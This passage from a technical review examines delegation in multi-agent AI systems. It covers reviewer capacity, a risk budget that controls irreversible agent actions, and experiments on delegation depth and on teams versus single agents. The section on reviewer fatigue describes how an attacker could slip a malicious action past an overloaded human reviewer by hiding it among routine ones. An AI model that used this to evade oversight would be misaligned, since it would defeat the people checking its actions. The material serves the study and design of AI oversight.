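Missed errors also take up the reviewer's time. If 5% of the reviewed outputs come back later and need an hour of repair, each output takes eight minutes of human time on average, and the reviewer can handle only 7.5 an hour. Trees of agents probably lengthen the waits, since sibling agents often finish at about the same time and their requests arrive in bursts. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a reviewer trying to minimize total delay should respond to a long queue by checking fewer outputs and spending less time on each.

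### Dividing limited attention

Sending more decisions to a person can make a system less safe if the person gets tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further one. The test used 125 agent actions, most of them hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything. That fell to 42% when an automatic filter approved the 36% of actions it rated least risky.

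The filter was weak and the actions unusually difficult, so these percentages would not apply to ordinary use. Turan also assumed the effect of fatigue instead of measuring it in people. Still, the simulation shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. When the reviewer had to approve 88% of routine actions, hiding one malicious action behind 50 routine ones gave it a 40% chance of approval.

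*Minimal Oversight* (2026) makes the general case for uneven review. It recommends putting effort where it would improve quality most, which means reviewing agents that already do well only lightly. This requires knowing which agents are unreliable. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) provides an algorithm that learns this within a fixed budget of human checks. In a tree of agents, a similar approach might start by checking a few outputs from every branch, then focus on the branches where faults turn up.

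The quality of the reviews limits what any allocation can achieve. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases a system has to send to people to reach a given reliability, assuming those people are right between 80% and 100% of the time. Their assumed accuracy affected which targets were reachable more than the agents' ability did. For example, if every case goes to reviewers who are right 80% of the time, the system will be right 80% of the time however good its agents are.

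*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a way to manage both problems. An organization sets a maximum load for each reviewer, and above that load the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. The organization also plants known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. This gives an estimate of *d*, which is used in both the break-even and sampling formulas.

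### A risk budget for irreversible actions

Reviewing a sample afterwards is a poor safeguard for actions such as deploying code or sending private data, because the harm may already be done. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes separating the delegation of work from the delegation of authority to act. Agents can spawn children freely inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment where the children use computing resources but cannot affect the outside world. An agent needs authority only to take an irreversible action or use a tool that could lead to one.

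The whole tree shares a risk budget, for instance a 1% chance of catastrophe per run. Before each irreversible action, a separate control program needs an upper limit on the chance that the action causes a catastrophe, given everything known at that point. The program subtracts this amount from the budget, or blocks the action if too little is left. A parent can pass part of its budget to its children but cannot copy it. The program subtracts again when an agent retries an action that has already gone ahead, and it still subtracts when a human has approved the action.

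The proof that the budget works starts from the same rule as Banu's limit on error amplification: the chance of at least one catastrophe is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Each charge is at least as large as the chance it covers, and the charges never add up to more than the budget, so the chance of any catastrophe is at most 1%. With a limit of 0.1% per action, the budget covers ten actions. The proof holds for a tree of any shape, even if the actions are not independent.

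Agents can explore more when only their actions count against the budget, rather than every child they create. In Wang's simulation, a parent generated several candidate solutions and acted on the one that looked best. The budget was 5%, and each counted candidate used one percentage point. Counting every candidate limited the parent to five, while counting only the chosen one let it generate 14, the best number in this setup. The average value of the result, after a deduction for computing, rose from 0.697 to 0.737.

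### The authority reproduction number

Wang uses a simple model to show how risk grows without a budget. Every agent with authority has the same small probability *p* of causing harm and passes authority to a random number of children. The average number of children that receive authority per agent is the authority reproduction number, *R*. If each agent creates five children on average and 10% of them receive authority, *R* is 0.5.

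For a tree to be free of harm, its root must cause none, and the same must hold for the subtree of each authorized child. If the number of authorized children follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, the probability *h* of no harm anywhere satisfies

*h* = (1 − *p*)e^(*R*(*h* − 1)).

The solutions fall into three regimes. The table uses the approximations for small *p*.

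| *R* | Children given authority, out of five on average | Chance of harm for small *p* | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | *p*/(1 − *R*) | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 20% | √(2*p*) | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 30% | does not fall to zero | 58% | 58% |

When *R* is below 1, each line of authorized agents tends to die out. At 0.5, the tree has two authorized agents on average, so the risk is about twice that of a single agent. At exactly 1, most trees stay small but a few grow very large, and making every agent ten times safer reduces the total risk only about threefold. Above 1, the tree may never stop growing, which happens 58% of the time when *R* is 1.5. In an endless tree, some agent eventually causes harm no matter how safe each one is.

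The 58% floor depends on unlimited depth, so it doesn't apply to Claude Code's trees at their default depth. With three layers below the root and *R* at 1.5, a tree has about eight authorized agents on average, so at *p* = 0.001 the chance of harm is at most 0.8%. Giving authority to all 156 agents in the earlier example would still raise that chance to about 14%, so a depth limit alone doesn't keep the risk low.

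### What the risk budget depends on

The guarantee depends on the risk estimates, and an estimate that is correct on average can be wrong for the branches a parent selects. Suppose half the branches are harmless and the other half each have a 0.2% chance of causing harm. An estimate of 0.1% is correct on average. But if the parent tends to request authority for the difficult branches, and these are the risky ones, each request could carry a 0.2% risk, and ten actions that seemed to use up a 1% budget could carry a 2% risk. This selection can happen at every layer of a deep tree.

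Wang does not show how to obtain estimates that remain valid after selection. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a limit of 0.1% through testing alone would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, selected in the same way as in real use. Spreading a 1% budget over 100 actions would require a limit of 0.01% for each, and about 30,000 such trials.

The sandbox also has to keep agents from reaching private data or shared files, or the budget will miss some of the risk. The definition of catastrophe has to cover every harm that matters, since the budget leaves out the rest. Shared defects are another problem for the simple branching model. If there is a 1% chance that all the agents use a tool with a fatal flaw, the total risk is at least 1% no matter how low *p* is. The budget covers such common causes only if the estimates include them.

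Wang's numerical tests are all simulations with invented numbers and no working agents, so they illustrate the mathematics but don't show how safe a real system would be. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) presents the risk charge as a complement to fixed limits on what agents may do and use, including limits that still apply after an agent is copied or replaced. Such limits don't require a probability estimate. For example, every agent in the tree can be blocked from deleting the production database without anyone estimating how likely one is to delete it by mistake.

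## Experiments on deeper levels of delegation

In the models above, each added layer of delegation loses information at the handoff but keeps more errors out of the root agent's context. Few experiments have varied depth to see which effect is larger, and several of those use a method designed for texts too long to fit in a context window.

### Recursive language models

Suppose a person wants to know whether more of the 3,000 questions on a list are about places or about people. A model that reads the whole list at once tends to make mistakes, and a longer list might not fit in its context window. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep the list out of the context window.

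The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the root agent the text's length, a short extract, and instructions for reading the rest. The root then writes code, for example to split the list into batches of 100 questions and call a language model on each batch. The code stores the replies in further variables, and the root sees only a shortened version of what the code prints. The root repeats this cycle until it has a final answer. As with spawning by script, a short loop can start thousands of calls.

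At depth 0, the root can run code but cannot call another model. At depth 1, it can call only a plain language model that replies once and has no tools. At depth 2, the root can create a child that is itself an agent, with its own Python session and its own calls.

With GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering its calls, the method scored 56% at depth 1 on OOLONG, a test of counting and comparing unlabeled items across a long text. GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the text directly. On OOLONG-Pairs, which asks for every pair of users who meet some condition, the method raised the score from 0.1% to 58%. On questions about 1,000 documents, which together far exceeded GPT-5's context window, the method scored 91%.

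Much of this gain came from handling the text through code. At depth 0, with no delegation, the system scored 88% on the document questions and 44% on the pairs. Delegation mattered more on OOLONG, where the depth-0 score was only 36%, because code without a model can classify each line's question only roughly, by keywords. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) also attributes most of the gain on long texts to code and only a little to recursion.

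Recursive language models can reduce accuracy on tasks where a single prompt already works well. In *DAR* (2026), which tests reasoning about rules, GPT-5.1 was 86% accurate on an airline task with a direct prompt but only 12.5% accurate when run as a recursive language model. On a set of long reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues' method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but cut its mathematics score from 26% to 5.6%. Hints on how to split the problems raised the mathematics score to 32%, so poor decomposition probably caused much of the drop.

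### Allowing two and three layers

A 2026 revision of the paper gives results for depth limits from 0 to 3, with scores in percent:

| Test | Root model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | GPT-5 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 | 92 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 36 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58 | 65.5 | 76 |
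| Questions about code | Qwen3-Coder | 66 | 56 | 54 | 44 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | Qwen3-Coder | 46 | 44.7 | 68 | 68.7 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19 | 21.1 |

With GPT-5, the score on the pairs test improved with each added level of depth, while the other scores changed little or inconsistently beyond depth 1. The average cost per question rose slightly, from $0.33 at depths 1 and 2 to $0.39 at depth 3.

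The open model Qwen3-Coder did worse at depth 2 than at depth 1 on three of the four tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder made far more often than GPT-5 and which spread when the children also write code. However, they counted these errors only in depth-1 runs, and the explanation doesn't fit the large gain on the document questions.

OOLONG has only 50 tasks here and the pairs test has 20, and the published scores have no margins of error. A two-point difference on OOLONG amounts to one task. The instructions also change with the depth limit, because from depth 2 they describe a second kind of call and include advice on when the root should use it. The limit is only the maximum depth allowed, and a root may use less.

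### An independent reproduction

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested a second layer with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. (This is not the Wang who proposed the risk budget.) The tests were OOLONG, with texts at most half as long as in the original, and a simple search for one item hidden in a long text. The scores are again in percent:

| Test | Model | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
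|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60 | 55 |
| Hidden item | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Hidden item | Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

"Model alone" means the model read the text directly. This differs from depth 0 in the earlier table, where the root already used code, so the step to depth 1 here adds both code and delegation.

The runs also became much slower. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on average to find the hidden item by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi K2 took up to 545.5 seconds per question at depth 2. Token use did not rise in proportion to the time taken, and for DeepSeek on the hidden-item test it fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2. Part of the delay probably comes from Zhang and colleagues' software, which makes its calls one after another. A harness that runs children in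 parallel could be much faster.

Wang describes three types of failure:

- **Losing track of the text.** Asked for the "magic numbers" in a passage, DeepSeek at depth 2 listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training.
- **Returning code instead of an answer.** Kimi K2 had counted five items but returned the line of Python that would print the count. This example is from depth 1, so a second layer is not needed to cause it.
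- **Checking without end.** DeepSeek at depth 2 spent more than 12 minutes on one question and wrote out a long derivation instead of the short answer requested.

Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in a run with Qwen3-Coder. The root had the correct list of pairs in a variable, but it repeated the work five times and then returned a wrong answer it had written itself.

Wang's evidence against a second layer is weaker than it looks in the table. Each score comes from a single run of 20 tasks. Between depths 1 and 2, Kimi K2's drop on OOLONG amounts to one task and DeepSeek's to less than two. The largest drop, from 85% to 70%, amounts to three tasks. Even if only three results changed, all for the worse, chance alone would make all three change in the same direction a quarter of the time. Wang argues that the effects are large enough to make up for the small sample, but the accuracy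 example is the fall from 100% to 70% between the model alone and depth 2, which doesn't isolate the effect of the second layer.

The 0% baseline is also misleading. According to Wang's appendix, DeepSeek found the answers but scored zero because it explained them at length instead of using the required format. The rise to 42.1% therefore doesn't measure how much recursion improved its reading. Kimi K2, which could handle these texts without recursion, lost more than 26 points with one layer of it.

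### Children with full tools

In Lumer and colleagues' design, every child is a full agent that can open files and run code. The 81% score mentioned earlier (81.36%, 95% interval 76.0 to 86.5) comes from 199 OOLONG tasks with texts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. With the same model, GPT-5, the single coding agent scored 71.75% and a recursive language model scored 64.38%.

The two comparison scores come from an earlier paper by other researchers. Lumer and colleagues did not have the results for individual tasks, so they treated 71.75% as exact, which puts the gain between 4.2 and 14.8 points. If the older score is about as uncertain as the new one and the errors are independent, the range widens to roughly 2 to 17 points. The gain is probably real, but its size is unclear.

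It also isn't clear that delegation helped with long texts, which are the main reason to use it. The new system scored at least 86% at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but averaged about 66% at lengths of 131,000 tokens and above. The paper gives the older agent's score only as an average over all lengths.

These results provide no evidence about a second layer of delegation. The system allowed three layers, but Lumer and colleagues did not vary the limit, and they report no run in which a child created a child. The children's standing instructions include nothing about spawning. Lumer and colleagues are also inconsistent about the first layer. They write that the parent produced a spawning script in every run, but their list of failures includes runs in which the parent answered directly.

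*AgentSpawn* (Costa, 2026) proposes a coding system that would create a child agent when measures such as failing tests or a nearly full context window pass a threshold. The abstract reports 34% more completed tasks than systems with a fixed layout and 42% less memory use. However, the conclusion lists building the prototype, testing it on the same benchmarks and letting child agents create their own as future work. The tables are also inconsistent, since one puts the gain over a single agent at 74% to 97%, while another gives completion rates of 67% and 45%, a gain of 49%. None of these figures can therefore be treated as measurements, and the depth limit of three is a proposal.

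### Training models to delegate

The models in these tests had no special training in delegation (apart from a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained for depth 1), so some of the losses may come from inexperience. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained models to delegate through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earns the most reward. One model plays every agent in the tree, and each agent receives the reward

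*s* + *λ* × (average success of its children),

where *s* measures success on the agent's own task and *λ* sets the size of the bonus for good delegation. With *λ* at 0.4, an agent that succeeds while three of its four children do earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. A program judged the children's success on crafting tasks, and another language model judged it elsewhere. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus only where the untrained model delegated too little, and set *λ* to 0 in their other main tests.

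When agents were rewarded for the number of successful children instead of the average, they learned to create many children for easy, unnecessary tasks, and the success rate eventually collapsed. Training also gives each layer of the tree equal weight, because leaf agents would otherwise dominate by their numbers. With both this weighting and separate rewards for each agent, success on medium-difficulty crafting tasks reached 89%, compared with 61% with neither.

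The clearest results come from a crafting game in which making one item may first require making several others, each with its own ingredients. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small 4-billion-parameter model on tasks four to six steps deep and tested it on tasks seven to nine steps deep. The recursive version solved 88% of these harder tasks, compared with 20% for a version trained to work alone. Some delegation trees went ten levels deep, although training had stopped at six.

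Extra computation doesn't explain this gap. When the lone agent had 25 attempts at each hard task, it solved only 48% of the tasks at least once, and the attempts took about twice as many steps as the recursive agent's runs. On the hard tasks both versions solved, the recursive agent processed about 1.2 million tokens and the lone agent 8.6 million. Most of the lone agent's tokens came from rereading its history, though rereading can be cheap if the provider stores that history.

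The benefit of depth is harder to isolate in the other two tests. On long transcripts of role-playing games, the recursive agent earned an average reward of 0.32 and the lone agent 0.20, but nearly all successful recursive runs used only one of the two available layers. On 50 research questions that required many web searches, the recursive agent answered 40% and the lone agent 24%. On the questions that only the recursive agent solved, it reached an average depth of 4, the maximum allowed. But on questions both could solve, it used 28 times as many tokens as the lone agent, so the extra searching may account for the gain.

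These results show that a trained model can use a deep tree well, but they don't establish that training removes the loss seen at depth 2. Gandhi and colleagues did not test the same trained model under different depth limits, so a version limited to one or two layers might have done equally well.

The crafting game also avoids most handoff problems. The parent gives the child an exact list of items and quantities, the two share one inventory, and each subtask is a smaller version of the original task. A parent that asks a child to investigate a bug has none of these advantages. On an easier task, finding one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first but ended up no better than the lone agent.

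### Tests with newer models

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, varied the depth limit for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model released in August 2026. Their system creates a child agent only where it predicts the remaining work depends on the earlier work through a single link. They tested it on research reports and everyday office-style tasks, with limits of one to three layers and two to six agents in total.

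With four agents, the score on the everyday tasks was 71.8 at depth 1, 66.4 at depth 2 and 63.2 at depth 3. On the research reports it was 55.2, 54.9 and 52.2. Depth 1 scored higher than depth 2 and used fewer input tokens in all eight possible comparisons across different numbers of agents. Each comparison keeps the maximum number of agents fixed, so it separates depth from tree size better than the other experiments do. The consistency also makes chance a less likely explanation than in Wang's study, although the eight comparisons share the same two sets of tasks.

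However, the trees were very small. Four agents can reach depth 3 only as a chain in which each parent has one child, so adding depth also removes parallel work. The everyday tasks averaged fewer than three places where the work could be cleanly split, which leaves little for a second layer to do. Yuan and colleagues also chose four agents and depth 1 as their standard setup after pilot tests, so the rest of the system may suit that depth best.

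Other recent models seldom use deep delegation when it is available. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) offered Claude Opus 4.8 recursive delegation on 108 desktop computer tasks. The model delegated on seven of them, and none of its subagents delegated further. An average over tasks like these would be very weak evidence about the effect of depth, even if the depth limit were three or ten.

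### Separating depth from other causes

Context length is a good reason to add one layer but rarely a second. A loop can start as many children as a long text requires, and each can read a piece that fits in its window. Length requires a second layer only when a single piece is still too long or the children's replies are too much for the root to combine, and none of the tests isolates such a case. In Zhang and colleagues' results, extra layers helped most clearly on the pairs test, but its texts are only 32,000 tokens long and fit easily in GPT-5's window, so the gain did not come from extra room.

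Stronger models may handle deeper delegation better, as the contrast between GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder suggests. But strength can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with more layers, while a trained model with only 4 billion parameters worked well in trees up to ten levels deep. Training and task structure probably matter at least as much.

Passing work down many layers does not necessarily destroy information either. In one run described in *Harness as a Language* (2026), agents handed a task on 69 times in a row, and the last one answered correctly. Each agent passed its full history to the next as a stored variable, so none had to summarize it. This was a single example and involved a chain rather than a tree, but it suggests that losses in deeper trees come mainly from what agents leave out or misunderstand at each handoff. Those losses can start with the first layer.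 In *Lost in Delegation*, systems that could choose whether to delegate did worse than a single agent in 22 of 32 combinations of model and question set, and better in seven.

The evidence therefore gives no general reason to delegate beyond one layer. The case for deeper trees is strongest when a task divides into smaller tasks of the same kind, each with an exact test of success. The crafting game has both features, as does the ten-level task tree behind the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A direct test would run one trained model on such tasks with a fixed token budget and vary only the depth limit.

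## Experiments comparing teams of agents with single agents

A single agent could often do the whole task itself, so even one layer of delegation has to be worth the extra resources it uses. The broadest comparison of teams with single agents is by Kim and colleagues, who tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team layout. They published the results in December 2025 and revised them in April 2026. An earlier section used their success rates to test the compounding formula.

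### How the scaling study worked

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator gives work to three agents over up to five rounds and combines the results, much like a parent agent with three child agents. In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also message each other.

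The six benchmarks covered financial analysis, web search, office tasks, command-line work, repairs to real software, and crafting items in Minecraft. The nine main models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most scores come from 50 to 100 tasks, but the command-line and software scores come from only 20 tasks each, so their margin of error is about 20 points either way.

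All the layouts had the same tools and task prompts and, according to Kim and colleagues, the same total budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. It isn't clear how closely the budgets matched. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the workers in a centralized team could take 45 between them (three agents, three steps each, five rounds). The published figures for success per 1,000 tokens also imply that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. If the teams did have more computation, the results make them look better than they would on equal budgets.

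### Large gains on some tasks and large losses on others

The table shows the single agent's average score on each benchmark and how much three of the team layouts changed it, in relative terms.

| Task | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web search | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
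| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The 80.8% gain is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70% loss is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all benchmarks and team layouts, the average change was −0.3%, so a team chosen without regard to the task would, on average, have done no better than a single agent.

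The run records suggest why the extremes differ so much. In the financial tasks, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent has to do these one after another and often stops before it has done enough research. In the crafting tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up budget the team needed for the task.

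Much of the gain on the financial benchmark did not require a coordinator. Independent agents scored about 55%, a gain over the single agent 70% as large as the centralized team's. Part of their gain may come from the scoring, since the benchmark grades answers against experts' lists of criteria, and three answers joined together are likely to meet more criteria than one.

### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain while the coordination overhead stays the same. Some of the software results fit this well. GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the tasks alone and 25% to 35% in teams, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70% alone and 45% to 60% in teams. Across the software and command-line benchmarks, the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

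The statistical support for the ceiling is weaker than the paper suggests. The 45% figure is the ratio of two regression coefficients, and the 95% interval for the numerator runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Since that interval includes zero, the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

There is also a problem with the test that Kim and colleagues cite for calling the ceiling their most robust finding. The term that represents it, the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, has a p-value of 0.004 at first. After a correction for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, the p-value rises to 0.105. The term that does pass is the single agent's score by itself, and its coefficient is positive. This means only that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher. (A related term, which links high single-agent scores to worse results in teams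 with more error amplification, also passes and gives the ceiling some support.)

Chance can produce a similar pattern. A single agent that scores unusually high on a set of 20 tasks was probably a little lucky, so a team of equal ability will tend to score lower. The ceiling is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb that adding agents needs a stronger reason the better a single agent already does.

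### Predicting the best layout

The full regression equation has 20 parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. This is not very surprising, because Kim and colleagues assigned each layout a single value for each measure, such as messages per turn, and used that value for all six benchmarks.

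The equation did better at ranking layouts. It identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a predictor based on model ability alone. However, the equation had already been fitted to other results from the same six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on a new benchmark are hard to predict.

They also tried three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on the web search tasks. The equation wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three. Centralized or decentralized teams did best, scoring 48% to 50%, compared with 45%, 36% and 34% for the single agents. With both Gemini models, independent agents slightly outperformed a single agent, although they had done badly on this benchmark in the main experiments. These results support using some kind of coordinated team for web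 search, but not using the equation to choose one. All twelve models are about a year old or older, and the gains and losses may be quite different with current models.

### Three different measures of error

The paper that gives the earlier amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 also puts the increase in errors for independent agents at only 4.6%. The figures are compatible because they measure different things:

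| Measure | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification: extra computing work caused by coordination failures, estimated from tokens in the run records | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Task-level amplification: share of tasks failed, divided by the single agent's share | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Change in the rate of factual errors, compared with a single agent | +4.6% | about −23% (average for all layouts in which agents check each other) |

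These results don't show a seventeenfold increase in wrong answers, and the meaning of the 17.2 figure is unclear. Kim and colleagues give no formula for calculating it from the tokens. They define it in terms of coordination failures, yet they recorded none among independent agents, which never communicate. Independent teams also took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of total work. In the regression, the measure had no detectable effect on success by itself (p = 0.66). The task-level ratio is the right measure for estimating how often a team will return a wrong answer.

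The error rates show that a coordinator can catch some factual errors, in line with the bound for a parent that checks its children. Errors from forgetting earlier information occurred at a rate of 8.3% in centralized teams, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% in single agents. Contradictions occurred at a rate of 9.1% in centralized teams, compared with 12.3% to 18.7% in single agents. But centralized teams completed no more tasks overall than single agents did, perhaps because coordination left less of the budget for the work. Coordination failures were most common in hybrid teams, at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralized teams.

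### A search for bugs with 45 agents

The teams in that study were small. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests with many more agents, including a search for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview the same prompt, their own virtual machines, and a shared forum where they could divide the work and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked alone on assigned sections of the code.

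The coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent ones 21, nearly a thirteenfold difference. However, the coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens (27 million compared with 6.5 million) and searched a wider area. The independent agents had instructions to focus on each project's core directories, and about half of the 266 vulnerabilities were outside those directories. If findings rise in proportion to tokens, the extra tokens account for a factor of about four and the wider area for a factor of about two. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 for coordination and everything else. Anthropic describes the two methods as using comparable numbers of tokens per vulnerability found in the core code.

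Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the 45 agents missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. If those 21 are representative, the 45 agents missed around 40% of the vulnerabilities that can be found in the core code. When completeness matters, a second search by a different method may therefore be worth running, even if the first found many vulnerabilities.

The choice of model also had a large effect. Coordinating agents running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities. Some of the 266 findings may be false alarms, because an agent rather than a person made the final decision about each one.

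### Work in which agents depend on each other

Anthropic tested a task in which, unlike in a search for bugs, one agent's failure might spoil another's work. Teams of up to 80 agents built a text-based fantasy game for the web over 12 hours. The agents shared a code repository and proposed changes through pull requests, which take effect only when an agent merges them into the main version.

All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic tried three prompts. One told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference.

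Agents running newer models coordinated better, though not always by working together. In teams of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned the requests. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share while also working on each other's files.

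Anthropic reported no attempt at the same game by a single agent, so the experiment can't show that a team does worse than one agent. Anthropic attributes the poor results partly to the models' bad taste in games, which would handicap a single agent just as much. Models with a high share of merged requests still produced bad games, so that share is not a measure of quality.

Another of Anthropic's tests does include a single agent. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts shared by all four agents favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17% to 36%. Agents in a group had to recognize that a fact only they knew was important,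 and then persuade the others. A parent agent might avoid some of these errors by asking its children for all their evidence as well as their conclusions.

### Failure categories from earlier systems

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had already cataloged many ways that teams of agents fail, using run records from seven systems that did coding, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read 150 records and identified 14 types of failure. Three annotators using these types reached a kappa of 0.88, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model then labeled records on a larger scale, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

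Across 1,642 records, 44.2% of the failures were in system design, such as an agent repeating a step or losing the history of the conversation. Another 32.3% were misalignment between agents, such as a conversation restarting and losing its progress. The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the result properly. Changes aimed at these problems raised success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. Cemri and colleagues concluded that many of the failures would need more sophisticated solutions.

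These percentages describe how teams failed and don't show whether a single agent would have failed less. A single agent can also repeat a step or skip a check. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the proportions are now mostly of historical interest. The proportions also depend on how the systems were designed. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent has its own context. That paper is about agents working for different people, but child agents in Claude Code usually have separate contexts too.

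### A strong planner with cheaper workers

A team that is no more accurate than a single agent can still be cheaper, because the parent and its children can run on different models. In July 2026, Anthropic published figures for a team in which Claude Fable 5 planned and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 did the work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure answers on the web, the team achieved 96% of the performance of Fable 5 alone at 46% of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*.

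The 96% figure understates the loss of accuracy. *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a guide from Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, reports that the team scored 86.8% at $18.53 per question and Fable 5 alone scored 90.8% at $40.56. The team therefore got 13.2% of questions wrong, about 1.4 times Fable 5's 9.2%. It saved about $22 per question but gave four more wrong answers per hundred, so it was the better choice only if a wrong answer cost less than about $550.

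The saving also depends on how much there is to read. BrowseComp questions took about 31 million tokens of reading each. Claude Fast reports that Lance Martin of Anthropic also looked at an easier subset that took about 0.37 million, and found that the same arrangement cost 60% more than Fable 5 alone and performed no better.

Each handoff between agents has a roughly fixed cost. Suppose a parent running Fable 5 writes a brief of 2,000 tokens, and a child running Sonnet 5 returns a report of the same length. Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and Sonnet 5's standard prices are $3 and $15. Writing and reading both texts costs about 16 cents. The child saves $7 for every million tokens it reads in the parent's place, so the handoff saves money overall once the child reads more than about 22,000 tokens. This estimate leaves out the child's other output and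 the discount for rereading stored text, so the break-even point will vary.

A cost comparison between a team and a single agent is fair only if both check their work equally well. In *Coordinator pattern*, a tutorial on Anthropic's developer site, Abrams (2026) had a team look up the entrance fees and reservation rules of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States. The team was about 2.5 times cheaper and three times faster than a single Fable 5 agent told to verify each fact in two sources. Without that instruction, a single agent read one source per fact and cost less than the team. Splitting the work into narrower tasks made the team more expensive, because each child agent has a setup cost.

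Fact-checking did not protect the team or the single agent from a mistake in the plan. Both listed the parks from memory and put Kings Canyon in tenth place instead of Great Smoky Mountains, then carefully verified two facts about the wrong park. A person could have caught this by reading the plan, but not by comparing the reports with their sources. Abrams recommends having a child agent check the list as well.

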